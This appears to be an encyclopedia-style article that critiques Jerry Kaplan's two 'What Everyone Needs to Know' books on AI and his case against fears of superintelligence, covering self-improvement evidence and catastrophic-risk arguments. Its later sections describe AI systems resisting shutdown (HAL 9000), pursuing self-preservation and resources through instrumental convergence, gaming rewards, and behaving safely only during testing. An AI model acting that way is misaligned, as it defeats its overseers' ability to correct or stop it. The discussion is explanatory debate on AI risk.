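# Jerry Kaplan's Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know

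## The two books and how they address general readers

Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and Silicon Valley entrepreneur, has written two introductions to artificial intelligence (AI) for readers with no technical training. Oxford University Press (OUP) published the first, *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know*, in October 2016 and the second, *Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know*, in February 2024. When the first book came out, the field's latest major success was a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. By the time of the second, the public could converse with ChatGPT in a web browser. In both periods, Kaplan told the public that AI is a powerful kind of automation, that society will need rules for it, and that the fear of machines taking over is misplaced.

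Kaplan studied the history and philosophy of science at the University of Chicago and earned a doctorate in computer science, specializing in AI, from the University of Pennsylvania in 1979. In 1987 he founded GO Corporation, an early tablet computer company. On its page for *Artificial Intelligence*, Oxford University Press also lists two posts at Stanford: a fellowship at the law school's Center for Legal Informatics and a lectureship in computer science, where Kaplan taught the history, philosophy, ethics and social impact of AI.

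Both books belong to OUP's *What Everyone Needs to Know* series, in which experts explain current subjects to students and other newcomers. The series had more than 140 titles by 2026, including volumes on jihad, depression and Antarctica, according to a flyer, Oxford University Press' *What Everyone Needs to Know*. Every volume consists of questions with short answers. Régine Debatty, in a *Book review* on her site We Make Money Not Art, reported that the questions in Kaplan's first book include whether an AI system may own property and whether it could commit a crime (yes, in Kaplan's view). Readers can start anywhere, and in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan (2024) compares the text to a buffet and says they can skip whatever bores them.

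### What the books cover

Each book has eight chapters:

| Chapter | *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) | *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defining Artificial Intelligence | The History of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2 | The Intellectual History of Artificial Intelligence | Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) |
| 3 | Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence | Likely Impact |
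| 4 | Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence | Future of Work |
| 5 | Artificial Intelligence and the Law | Risks and Dangers |
| 6 | The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Labor | Legal Status of GAIs |
| 7 | The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Social Equity | Regulation, Public Policy, and International Competition |
| 8 | Possible Future Impacts of Artificial Intelligence | Philosophical Issues and Implications |

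Law, labor and social equity fill most of the second half of the 2016 book. The 2024 book still covers work and law but has no separate chapter on equity, and it gives risks and regulation a chapter each. Philosophy moves from the middle of the book to the end, and Kaplan closes with a speculative "Outroduction".

The first question in the 2024 book is what AI is, and Kaplan answers that nobody has a good definition. The usual one goes back to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field. In 1955 he described the task as making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. Kaplan objects that nobody can define human intelligence well either, and that a one-dollar calculator is better at arithmetic than any person without being intelligent. How a machine gets its answer also matters. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, so a program can play perfectly by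 looking up each move in a table. Few people would call that AI, but most would use the term for a program that learned when to block by watching people play.

Much of this passage also appears in *What is artificial intelligence?*, a post on Oxford University Press' blog that ends by calling AI a "grab bag" of tools for problems that people solve with their native intelligence. The post also states that there is little reason, so far, to think that machine intelligence bears much relationship to human intelligence. Kaplan keeps this sentence in the 2024 book but adds a concession, "even if it looks a lot like it does."

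Generative AI, which Kaplan calls "GAI", means programs that produce new text, images, sound or software after training on large collections of data. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are generative AI systems trained mainly on text. In Kaplan's account, a large language model breaks words into fragments called tokens, roughly the size of syllables. It gives each token an "embedding", an ordered list of numbers that places the token on hundreds or thousands of scales of meaning derived from the training text. Because embeddings are numbers, they can be added and subtracted. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives the embedding for "queen". When a user types a request, the model finds where it fits among these meanings, determines the meaning of a reply and turns that into words. Kaplan compares embeddings to a dictionary, which also explains words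 only through other words.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly all of them. Kaplan blurs the distinction a little in the 2024 introduction, where he uses AGI for machines that "match or exceed" human intelligence and says, with qualifications, that it has arrived.

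### Why people fear AI, according to Kaplan

Kaplan sees AI as only automation, and he attributes many people's fear of it to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, motives or consciousness to a machine. He thinks many people share the blame for this habit.

Kaplan attributes some of the worry about AI to the name McCarthy gave the field. In the Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the transcript of a talk about the first book, he says that McCarthy, then a junior professor at Dartmouth, wanted a field of his own, separate from "cybernetics", the study of control systems associated with the famous Norbert Wiener of MIT. McCarthy therefore used the term "artificial intelligence" for the subject of his 1956 summer conference. Kaplan ranks the phrase among the great marketing successes in history and thinks that nobody would be worried if McCarthy had settled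 for "symbolic systems". A few months after the talk, in *AI's PR Problem*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Kaplan (2017) proposed "anthropic computing" as a less spooky label. The choice is odd because "anthropic" means "relating to human beings" and so keeps the comparison he wanted people to drop.

McCarthy's own account confirms the story about Wiener. Reviewing *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the field, he recalled that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape cybernetics and to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. A Stanford biography, *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, gives another motive. McCarthy had co-edited a book called *Automata Studies* and noticed that the title stirred little excitement.

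Kaplan's step from the name to the fear is much weaker. In the talk he says that science fiction took up McCarthy's phrase, but the fiction came first. The linguist Emily Bender lists earlier examples in an encyclopedia article (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), including Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot". In Čapek's play, which appeared thirty-six years before the Dartmouth conference, the robots rise up and nearly exterminate humanity. A duller name might have kept this old fear away from computer science departments for a while, but it could not have prevented the fear.

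Kaplan also blames the people who stage demonstrations. *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and seemed pleased because its makers had given it the means to do so. In the article, Kaplan complains of public figures outside the field and "a few within" it who tolerate overblown press reports. He is harsher in the 2024 introduction, where he counts faces, synthetic voices and dancing robots among the great failings of the whole field. He says researchers want attention to advance their careers, since it brings grants and tenure, and that they get even more of it by posing as the last defense against a superintelligent monster.

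Perhaps some researchers do issue warnings to get attention, but that has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Reassurance also helps sell books. OUP promotes the 2016 book partly by saying that it "debunks the notion that machines are going to rise up and take over."

In the 2024 book, Kaplan also blames the companies that build chatbots for making them seem human. He writes in the introduction that ChatGPT speaks in the first person because its designers wanted it to seem lifelike. He would rather have readers think of it as a way of consulting what humanity has written down. If someone asks for a fruitcake recipe, for example, the reply blends the approaches of many cooks. In an interview for Huawei's company magazine, *This is gonna change everything*, he called the talking "just the interface".

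Kaplan does not keep to this himself. In the 2024 introduction he mocks the idea that machines might form intentions, yet a few pages earlier, explaining in earnest how a language model works, he writes that it formulates "what it intends to communicate". He also describes GAIs as telling white lies and showing empathy and compassion. The acknowledgments jokingly thank GPT-4, the model behind some versions of ChatGPT, for its patience during late-night discussions. In the 2016 talk Kaplan thought it was a mistake to call machines creative, but in the Huawei interview he calls them creative "for lack of a better word". That seems about right, since plain English has few other words for a thing that converses. Some anthropomorphism would therefore survive even if every company stopped its chatbots from saying "I".

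### How Kaplan persuades

Kaplan deliberately writes in the first person and addresses the reader as "you". In a note on style in the 2024 book, he explains that this allows more colloquial and vivid language, and he advises anyone it irritates to "chillax". He also tells readers who enjoy wild speculation that they may read the last chapter and then ask for their money back.

Kaplan likes household comparisons. The best, from the 2016 talk, is a kitchen full of gadgets that you cannot see into. Judging only by the food that comes out, you might conclude that a marvelous mechanical chef is inside. Kaplan was arguing that the famous successes at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go came from different tools, so together they give no evidence of one growing intelligence. This is a real argument, but it depends on each gadget doing one job, and Kaplan himself calls the systems of 2024 "remarkably universal",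 since the same program writes a sonnet and explains how to change a tire. The introduction to the 2024 book uses the phone bill instead. Databases let a phone company work out in an instant what skilled clerks used to calculate by hand, and generative AI is supposed to do the same for text, pictures and sound, which never fitted into rows and columns.

Kaplan also uses ridicule. At the Carnegie Council, a listener named Michael Kaufman complained that Kaplan had dismissed Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as outsiders to the field without saying why superintelligence was no threat over the next hundred years. Kaplan answered with his kitchen example, then said there is more reason to plan for aliens landing than for superintelligence, since aliens could at least turn up at any minute. He compared worrying about a robot revolt like the one in the television series *Westworld* to worrying about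 zombies when there aren't any. When Kaufman pressed him about the longer run, Kaplan conceded that he could not say what would happen in 100 or 200 years. That concession is hard to reconcile with his jokes, because Kaufman had asked about the next hundred years.

Kaplan chooses every question in a book of questions and answers, and there is no Michael Kaufman to ask a follow-up, so he can close a subject with a joke. In the 2024 introduction, he ends his discussion of the worry that machines will decide they no longer need us with "No Virginia, there is no Santa Claus", reversing a famous 1897 newspaper editorial that assured a little girl Santa Claus was real. He also brings back the aliens in a different role, writing that talking to a language model feels as if aliens had landed and were playing a trick on humanity.

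The 2024 book adds a summary at the start of each chapter, which GPT-4 wrote and Kaplan lightly edited. The first chapter's summary competently covers the chapter's milestones, from the chess computer Deep Blue to ChatGPT, and gives skeptical readers a sample of the technology before Kaplan explains it.

The other is a list of fifteen predictions, which future readers can use to work out Kaplan's "batting average" and decide whether to keep reading. Among them are electronic lawyers arguing before electronic arbitrators, free or cheap open models about as good as those of the big companies, and lonely people turning to chatbots for comfort. Few popular authors open with their forecasts and invite readers to score them. But Kaplan gives no years, so a forecast that has not come true can always be called early. Nor would any of the fifteen test his view of a machine takeover. The closest is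 a prediction that GAIs will someday inspect their own workings and may help improve their own designs, which is unlikely to reassure people who worry about superintelligence.

### "Both sides"

OUP advertises the series as "balanced and authoritative". That balance is hardest to find in Kaplan's discussion of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He raises it in the 2024 introduction, while considering whether generative AI will be a net benefit to society. He expects that it will, mentions propaganda and the chance that the gains go mostly to the rich, and then calls the concern about existential risk "vastly overblown". He immediately adds that "the verdict on this may be years away" and that much can be argued "on both sides".

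Kaplan doesn't make clear what "this" refers to. If he means the net benefit, the paragraph is consistent, because he leaves the overall balance open and treats extinction as a side issue that is already settled. If he means existential risk, he has announced a verdict and then postponed it for years. The first reading fits the rest of the introduction better. A few pages later he writes that treating capable programs as an emerging threat has a "long and disreputable history", and that "there is no 'they'" to come for us. So his promise of two sides covers jobs, propaganda and inequality, but the introduction includes little of the case for taking extinction risk seriously.

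The publisher was no more consistent in 2016. OUP promises a debunking, but its description of the book on the same page predicts a time when "machines pursue goals independent of their creators" and outperform people, which is close to the fear the book is supposed to debunk.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the explanations but wanted more depth. An unsigned Kirkus review of the 2024 book, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, praises its "remarkably clear explanation of the technology itself" but finds the philosophical discussions the weakest part, too abridged to be useful; on free will, Kaplan refers readers to Wikipedia. Debatty, who read the 2016 book for the ethics, found the opening surprisingly technical and began to like the book at chapter 4, on philosophy. She wanted more detail on several issues and attributed its absence to the format.

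The German business-computing scholar Matthias Knoll reviewed a translation of the 2016 book (Knoll (2020), in *Rezension „Künstliche Intelligenz*) and found it entertaining, with helpful analogies. He thought one could fault it for having too few "hard facts", but that supplying them was never its aim. He also praised the book for taking away fears, but neither he nor the other two reviewers asked whether those fears are justified.

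The remaining coverage is closer to publicity. OUP prints a line of praise each from Alexander Armbruster of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and Peter Tyers of *Concatenation*, but publishers choose which praise to print. In January 2024, Publishers Weekly ran an unsigned feature on the second book that consists largely of Kaplan's own statements, with no assessment of them. Publishers Weekly was also offering free advance copies that month.

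The complaint in Kirkus is brief but important. Much of Kaplan's reassurance depends on whether a machine can have a mind or want anything, which is a philosophical question.

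## Whether machines can surpass human intelligence

Kaplan has answered this question three different ways in ten years. In the 2016 talk on the first book, he compared the search for AGI to medieval attempts to turn lead into gold. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he wrote that AGI had more or less arrived. In July 2026 he argued in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, that intelligence is too subjective to allow comparisons between machines and people. Each time he concluded that superintelligence was nothing to worry about. But his reasons changed, and some of the later ones undercut the earlier ones.

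### The bag of tools

In his Carnegie Council talk, Kaplan mainly argued that different AI techniques won at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, so the wins do not add up to progress toward one system that handles many kinds of problems. He likened seeing them that way to climbing a tree and claiming progress toward the Moon. He said a general machine might come one day, but it would take "something very different than what we're doing today."

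In 2016 the premise about separate tools was mostly true. Deep Blue could not have answered a single quiz question. But a common method was already spreading. Kaplan told the audience that neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells that find patterns in data, had become the dominant approach. In his *Communications of the ACM* article from about the same time, he conceded that similar tools were used for high-speed trading, tracking objects in videos and predicting the spread of disease. He attributed this to features these tasks share, such as enormous collections of digital examples. That explanation is reasonable, but it does not restrict the method to a narrow set of tasks, because people have digitized examples of almost everything they do. In December 2017, a year after the talk, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which had learned chess, Go and the Japanese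 game shogi with a single method.

By 2024 Kaplan had given up the premise. In the introduction to the second book, he contrasts older systems, each built for one job, with generative AI programs, which he calls "Jacks of all trades, and masters of most." His explanation for this generality is even harder to reconcile with the talk. He credits it mostly to more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms, and less to any scientific breakthrough. He writes that new abilities often appear unexpectedly when developers simply build a bigger system. On this account, people got much closer to general intelligence by extending the methods they already had. Kaplan doesn't do so in the introduction, but one could defend the 2016 forecast by pointing to the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models use.

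### The missing scale

In the talk, Kaplan also attacked what he called the myth that intelligence is a linear scale. He said people imagine machines moving up this scale, extend the trend with some hand-waving about exponential curves, and conclude that machines will soon pass us. That projection fails if the scale does not exist. This criticism was part of his argument that there is "not a shred of evidence" of a path to superintelligence, but he told the audience he had no time to explain why there is no such scale.

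Kaplan gives reasons in the later writings. The first chapter of the 2024 book and the 2026 essay both cite Howard Gardner, a psychologist who divides intelligence into separate kinds, such as musical and linguistic. Kaplan calls Gardner's framework "controversial" in the book and a "landmark theory" in the essay. The essay also makes the more sweeping claim that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty or virtue. In the book, Kaplan still grants that calling one person smarter than another is meaningful, at least in many contexts, and that some markers of intelligence correlate highly with others.

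Even if no single number can capture intelligence, that would not show that machines cannot surpass us. If a machine does better than a person at proving theorems, diagnosing illness and writing software, it has surpassed the person at those tasks, and nobody needs to decide how much each one counts. The lack of a single scale matters only when the machine is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, which describes the machines of 2016 well and still describes many current ones. But superintelligence means being far ahead on nearly everything. Kaplan's *Communications of the ACM* article describes it as the ability to outperform humans "at any task it may choose to undertake", which involves no scale. A reader made much the same objection in a comment under the 2026 essay, asking what beauty and virtue had to do with it and whether Kaplan denied that AI was getting better at programming,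 writing and mathematics.

### "A qualified yes"

Kaplan made two arguments in 2024 that AGI has arrived. First, he describes how a large language model gets from the meaning of a request to the meaning of a reply, which he thinks is a fair description of general intelligence. He answers the objection that the model merely picks the next word by saying that pianists merely pick the next key. Second, language models score as well as or better than most people on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and on the bar exam for lawyers. He writes that we don't know enough about brains to compare the inner workings, "but we can measure the results." In his "qualified yes," he credits the machines with ability but not with minds, feelings or desires.

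Two paragraphs later, Kaplan calls benchmarking machine intelligence against human intelligence "a fool's errand." But he has just used the SAT and the bar exam as benchmarks of this kind. If the comparison is foolish, he loses half of his evidence for AGI. In the 2026 essay he resolves the conflict by no longer using the bar exam as evidence. He calls a passing score "hardly surprising", since the exam largely tests recall, and says it does not show that a machine is competent to practice law.

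There is a good point in this, which Kaplan puts best in the first chapter of the 2024 book. When a student is quick at sums, we assume that the same brain can handle comparable problems. We cannot assume this of a machine, so we learn less from the same score. We should still compare machines with people, but give the machines harder and more varied tests, including the actual work of lawyers.

A model cannot solve an open problem in mathematics by recall, because nobody has found the solution. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used AI to obtain new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity.

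Kaplan attributes feats like these to quick and systematic search. His 2026 essay discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws. He suspects that many were the same few bugs in different forms, and he thinks the model succeeded by exploring "the full range of possible exploits". He also considers such exploration the main reason for the wins at chess and Go. But no computer can explore the full range in these cases. Kaplan himself writes in the book's first chapter that there are about 10^120 possible chess games, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and that much of AI research deals with problems too big to solve by listing every possibility. A program that succeeds at such problems has to be good at choosing where to look. In the same chapter he even grants a "practical equivalence" between picking an answer out of an enormous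 number of possibilities and finding it by insight. If the two are equivalent in practice, calling a feat a search does not make it less impressive.

New results of this kind are strong evidence about machines' ability in mathematics, where others can check an answer step by step, but weaker evidence about their ability in law or management, where a right answer is harder to recognize. In an account of GPT-5's use in science, OpenAI also calls expert oversight essential.

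### Whether self-improvement levels off

The route usually proposed from human-level AI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. In the 2026 essay, Kaplan calls it "entirely feasible" that AI systems could improve themselves autonomously and incrementally. But he objects that programs writing programs are nothing new and that the process has to level off.

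Kaplan draws his first objection from his own career. He remembers programmers who worked in assembly language, close to the machine's instructions, and dismissed Fortran as "not real programming." Later languages hid more of the detail, until one command could set off thousands of operations. He sees chatbots, which accept plain English, as the end point of this development. On this view, a computer that "programs itself" is only translating a specification into code, as computers have done for decades.

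This is good history, but it concerns a different process. In a 2026 note published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, two of its researchers complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently. They are interested in whether AI speeds up AI research, and translation alone does not do that. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code for the machine, can translate its own code and run faster as a result. But the faster copy produces the same translations as before, so the gain comes only once. An AI that discovered a better way to train AI could lead to a successor that discovers a still better way.

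For the second objection, Kaplan imagines writing a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. He cuts the time to one second, then to a tenth of a second. However much he improves it, the browser can never fetch a page before the user asks for it. He argues that virtually all real processes reach a limit like this, so self-improvement cannot continue indefinitely.

The first improvement to the browser saves nine seconds, the second saves nine-tenths of a second, and all later ones together can save only the remaining tenth. The savings shrink quickly, but the number of pages loaded per second still rises tenfold each time, from 0.1 to 1 to 10. Kaplan is right that there is a limit, since no signal travels faster than light, but he gives no reason to think it lies anywhere near human ability. Even the ten-second version is faster than a person sent to a library to copy out the page.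 Pocket calculators also have a top speed, and it is far beyond that of the skilled human "calculators" Kaplan describes in his first chapter. His argument is reassuring only if AI will level off at around our level, a premise he doesn't supply.

Other skeptics have better versions of this argument, about how fast progress would be on the way to the limit. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) disputes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. If intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to itself (dI/dt = kI, where k is a constant), it grows exponentially. If the rate is proportional to the square of intelligence (dI/dt = kI²), intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But if the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence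 (dI/dt = k log I), intelligence after time T grows roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post considers it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in computer chess, but acknowledges that nobody knows.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, accounts for the time each cycle of self-improvement takes. It shows that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly toward zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. So even if Kaplan is right that improvement "without limit" is a fantasy, he could still be wrong to be unconcerned.

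The most detailed recent case for his side comes from the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Better AI speeds up research, but each advance is harder to find and costs more than the last, and at present the added difficulty outweighs the help. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a related drag, in which more of the work becomes repetition and waste as a laboratory applies more computing power and AI agents to a problem.

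These are serious reasons to doubt an explosion, and better ones than the browser example. But they are not very reassuring about superintelligence. Naam thinks narrow superintelligence already exists and expects very rapid progress. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the piece, calls himself agnostic about the explosion but writes in the introduction that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" with or without one.

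### How far the loop has closed

In 2016 AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to measure, but figures are now available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks the company's agents received in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, compared with 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development."

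However, a two-to-four-hour task is only a piece of a research project. Finding better ways to train AI is the part of research that would make the loop powerful, and agents' success rate on short, assigned tasks does not show whether they can do it.

The evidence on overall speed is more confusing. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

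In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for the recent leap in progress that doesn't depend on AI improving itself. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then got two years of ordinary human research into its models all at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that progress is accelerating, but his reading of the data fits this explanation well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply.

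Two general indexes of capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss data, according to a METR research note of December 5 that the Swedish news site Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use long outputs. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, but one of its four measures showed none. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. That pattern could mean that Anthropic benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers.

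AI progress has sped up, but nobody has yet shown that the use of AI to do AI research is the main cause. The question may get harder to settle, judging by the title of METR's survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

Jerry Kaplan's objection to single numbers seems more convincing here than it did as an argument against superintelligence. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (not to be confused with Jerry), also writes that pretraining loss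 does not account for reinforcement learning and has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. But he published Anthropic's own loss curve because he thinks a flawed measure is still useful, whereas Jerry Kaplan treats the flaws as a reason to stop measuring.

### Four predictions

In the 2024 introduction, Kaplan expected generative AI to learn continuously, updating its "internal world models" during use and so overcoming its "digital amnesia" between conversations. He was partly right, in that systems now carry much more forward than they did in 2023. OpenAI, for example, improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive games, by using one setting that retains earlier reasoning and another that condenses a long history. But this is closer to keeping good notes than to learning, because the neural network itself doesn't change.

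Kaplan also predicted that developers would adequately control hallucination, the tendency to make things up, through vetted training data, references to sources and some measure of confidence. They had not done so by the time of GPT-5. In its account of the model's scientific work, OpenAI warned that GPT-5 could invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs. OpenAI's safeguard at the time was expert oversight, which Kaplan did not list among his remedies. The company has since built several newer models, so this assessment may be out of date.

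The forecast was that programs would inspect their own workings and so perhaps help improve their own designs. They already help, as OpenAI's figures show, but they do it by writing code and running experiments, as human researchers do, without first inspecting their own workings. In the 2026 essay Kaplan points out that users can click on a chatbot's "thinking…" indicator and read its deliberations. This does not give the program a view of its own network.

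The last of the four is Kaplan's forecast that generative AI will consistently fall short on certain tasks because of its basic design. Many people agree with him, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that a growing number of researchers consider the language-model approach a dead end. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a reason for caution about such claims, because part of what looked like the model's limit came from two settings. Kaplan's forecast would be hard to disprove, since he names no task and restricts it to the technical approach of the time. A few pages earlier, he remarks that upgrades tend to remove limitations as soon as someone points them out.

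## Whether machines could pursue goals of their own

In his 2026 essay for Persuasion, Kaplan predicts that even a superintelligent machine would do nothing until someone gave it a task, as its designers intended. He explained to Publishers Weekly in January 2024 that generative AI systems "don't want anything." In the introduction to the 2024 book, he writes that the machines are not coming for us, because there is no "they".

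He backs the slogan with several other claims. Computers have only the goals that people give them, and a system that departs from those goals has a bug. Off switches and circuit breakers can stop a machine that gets out of control. Nobody will accidentally build a machine capable of wiping out humanity, because building one would take great effort and expense. Companies already use human feedback to teach their models how to behave.

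### Minds and goals

In the 2024 introduction, Kaplan writes that there is "no one home", a claim about minds. He is less sure elsewhere. When a listener at the Carnegie Council asked in 2016 whether machines could become sentient, Kaplan called this a religious question and said that nobody knows what human consciousness is. In November 2023 he wrote online that his new book would make a watertight case that computers cannot be conscious, followed by a watertight case that they can. If he finds both cases convincing, he is not justified in asserting that no one is home.

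For safety, whether a machine acts in pursuit of goals matters more than whether it has a mind. A chess program feels nothing about winning, but its opponent should still expect it to keep finding moves that lead to checkmate. Kaplan grants in the introduction that generative AI programs, given suitable training and instructions, can behave as if they had goals and desires, and the case for worrying about AI requires only that behavior.

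Oxford University Press's description of the 2016 book refers to machines that "pursue goals independent of their creators", then calls it "beside the point" whether we regard them as conscious or unwitting. This catalogue copy doesn't match what Kaplan was saying at the time. Two months after the book came out, he told the Carnegie Council audience that a machine going off on its own would be "a design mistake" and an engineering problem.

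### Bugs

Kaplan still held this view in 2026. In the Persuasion essay, he argues that a self-improving AI system can only get better at carrying out the goals people set. If it does anything else, it has a "bug", which he defines as a failure to carry out the user's intentions faithfully. He considers a bug quite different from a system developing its own goals.

AI researchers call such a failure misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. That is almost exactly how Kaplan defines a bug, so he agrees that the problem can occur, but the word "bug" makes it sound routine. In ordinary software, a programmer can look for the faulty line and change it. A neural network's behavior comes from training instead, and the developers may not know which part of the training produced it.

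In the online discussion of November 2023, Kaplan added that a system could override its assigned goals only if someone had designed it to, in which case overriding them would be its assigned goal. Since he classes any disobedience that wasn't designed as a bug, nothing a machine did could count as pursuing a goal of its own. His claim can't be refuted, but only because of how he labels the behavior, and he hasn't shown that the behavior won't happen.

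### HAL 9000

At the 2016 talk, a listener named Don Simmons asked about machines doing harmful things that people cannot control. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Kaplan's retelling, HAL wrongly predicts that a part will fail, and the crew decide to turn HAL off. HAL then decides that the mission is so important that it should kill them. Kaplan called the premise laughable and asked how hard it could be for an engineer to build in the rule that killing people is not a good idea.

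Earlier that evening, he had given the audience a reason to think it might be very hard. He had said that the greatest challenge for AI over the next 10 to 20 years would be making sure that systems follow normal social conventions, and Kaplan's rule for HAL is one of those conventions.

In Kaplan's own summary, HAL is trying to complete the mission its makers gave it, and the crew are about to switch it off. It doesn't hate them or want freedom. This account is close to the argument Kaplan most needs to answer.

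### How a badly chosen goal could lead to disaster

The best-known version of that argument is in *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which OUP published in 2014, two years before Kaplan's *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Danger Ahead With AI*, the slides of a skeptical lecture, Wilks (2019) lists what Bostrom's argument requires. The first superintelligence must gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Its final goals may have little to do with ours. It will pursue subgoals that almost any intelligence would, such as self-preservation. And its good behavior in a test environment may be no guide to what it does later.

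Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the debate in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* and present a version of the argument that does not require a single dominant machine. They state that it does not assume machines will become conscious or have humanlike desires. It goes roughly as follows.

Developers build systems that pursue goals because such systems are good at complicated work. They may do this deliberately, or goal pursuit may emerge from training a system to do a complex task well.

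A system can end up pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. In one experiment, developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A system can also learn a bad habit when the reward is correct. Another team trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which was sensible, but it kept picking them up in places that had no monsters.

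The system then pursues subgoals that would help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The thesis that agents with very different goals will share these subgoals is called instrumental convergence. For example, a machine built to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing power, and it would need to stay switched on to keep proving theorems.

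A system like this might gain power by being far more capable than people, or by working as a very large number of cooperating copies. People might also hand power over, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Conflict follows because people might interfere with the system's goal, and because they depend on resources it could use.

People might deploy such a system anyway because companies and governments compete, some people don't believe the warnings, and a system can seem safe during development but become dangerous later.

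Kaplan could accept every step of this argument and still say that there is no "they". He insists in the introduction that if machines harm us, it will be "our own doing". That would be true, since people would have chosen the goal and the training, but the system would be no easier to stop.

The argument has weak points, and one of the objections in the review closely resembles Kaplan's view. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suspects that instrumental convergence seems plausible because people anthropomorphize machines. Eric Drexler argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. Drexler's argument is the best support for Kaplan's picture of a machine that waits for input, but it concerns what developers could build, and many of them are now building agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

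Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might abandon a monstrous one. Bales and coauthors reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals. They also consider the subgoals individually. Peter Salib, for example, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals.

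Goertzel's other objection seems the strongest. It is that the goals of future systems will depend on human intentions, training data and technical limits, so it may not matter what would be useful for most conceivable goals. The dispute then becomes a question about what training produces, which people can investigate. Bales and coauthors think the dispute is unsettled, and they advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, not to prove them.

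### The exchange with Tomas Pueyo

Kaplan addressed this argument most directly in the November 2023 discussion with the writer Tomas Pueyo, who had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Kaplan told him to calm down. He wrote that AI was automation and that it would take a Manhattan Project to build a system that could wipe out humanity, and even then he doubted it would work.

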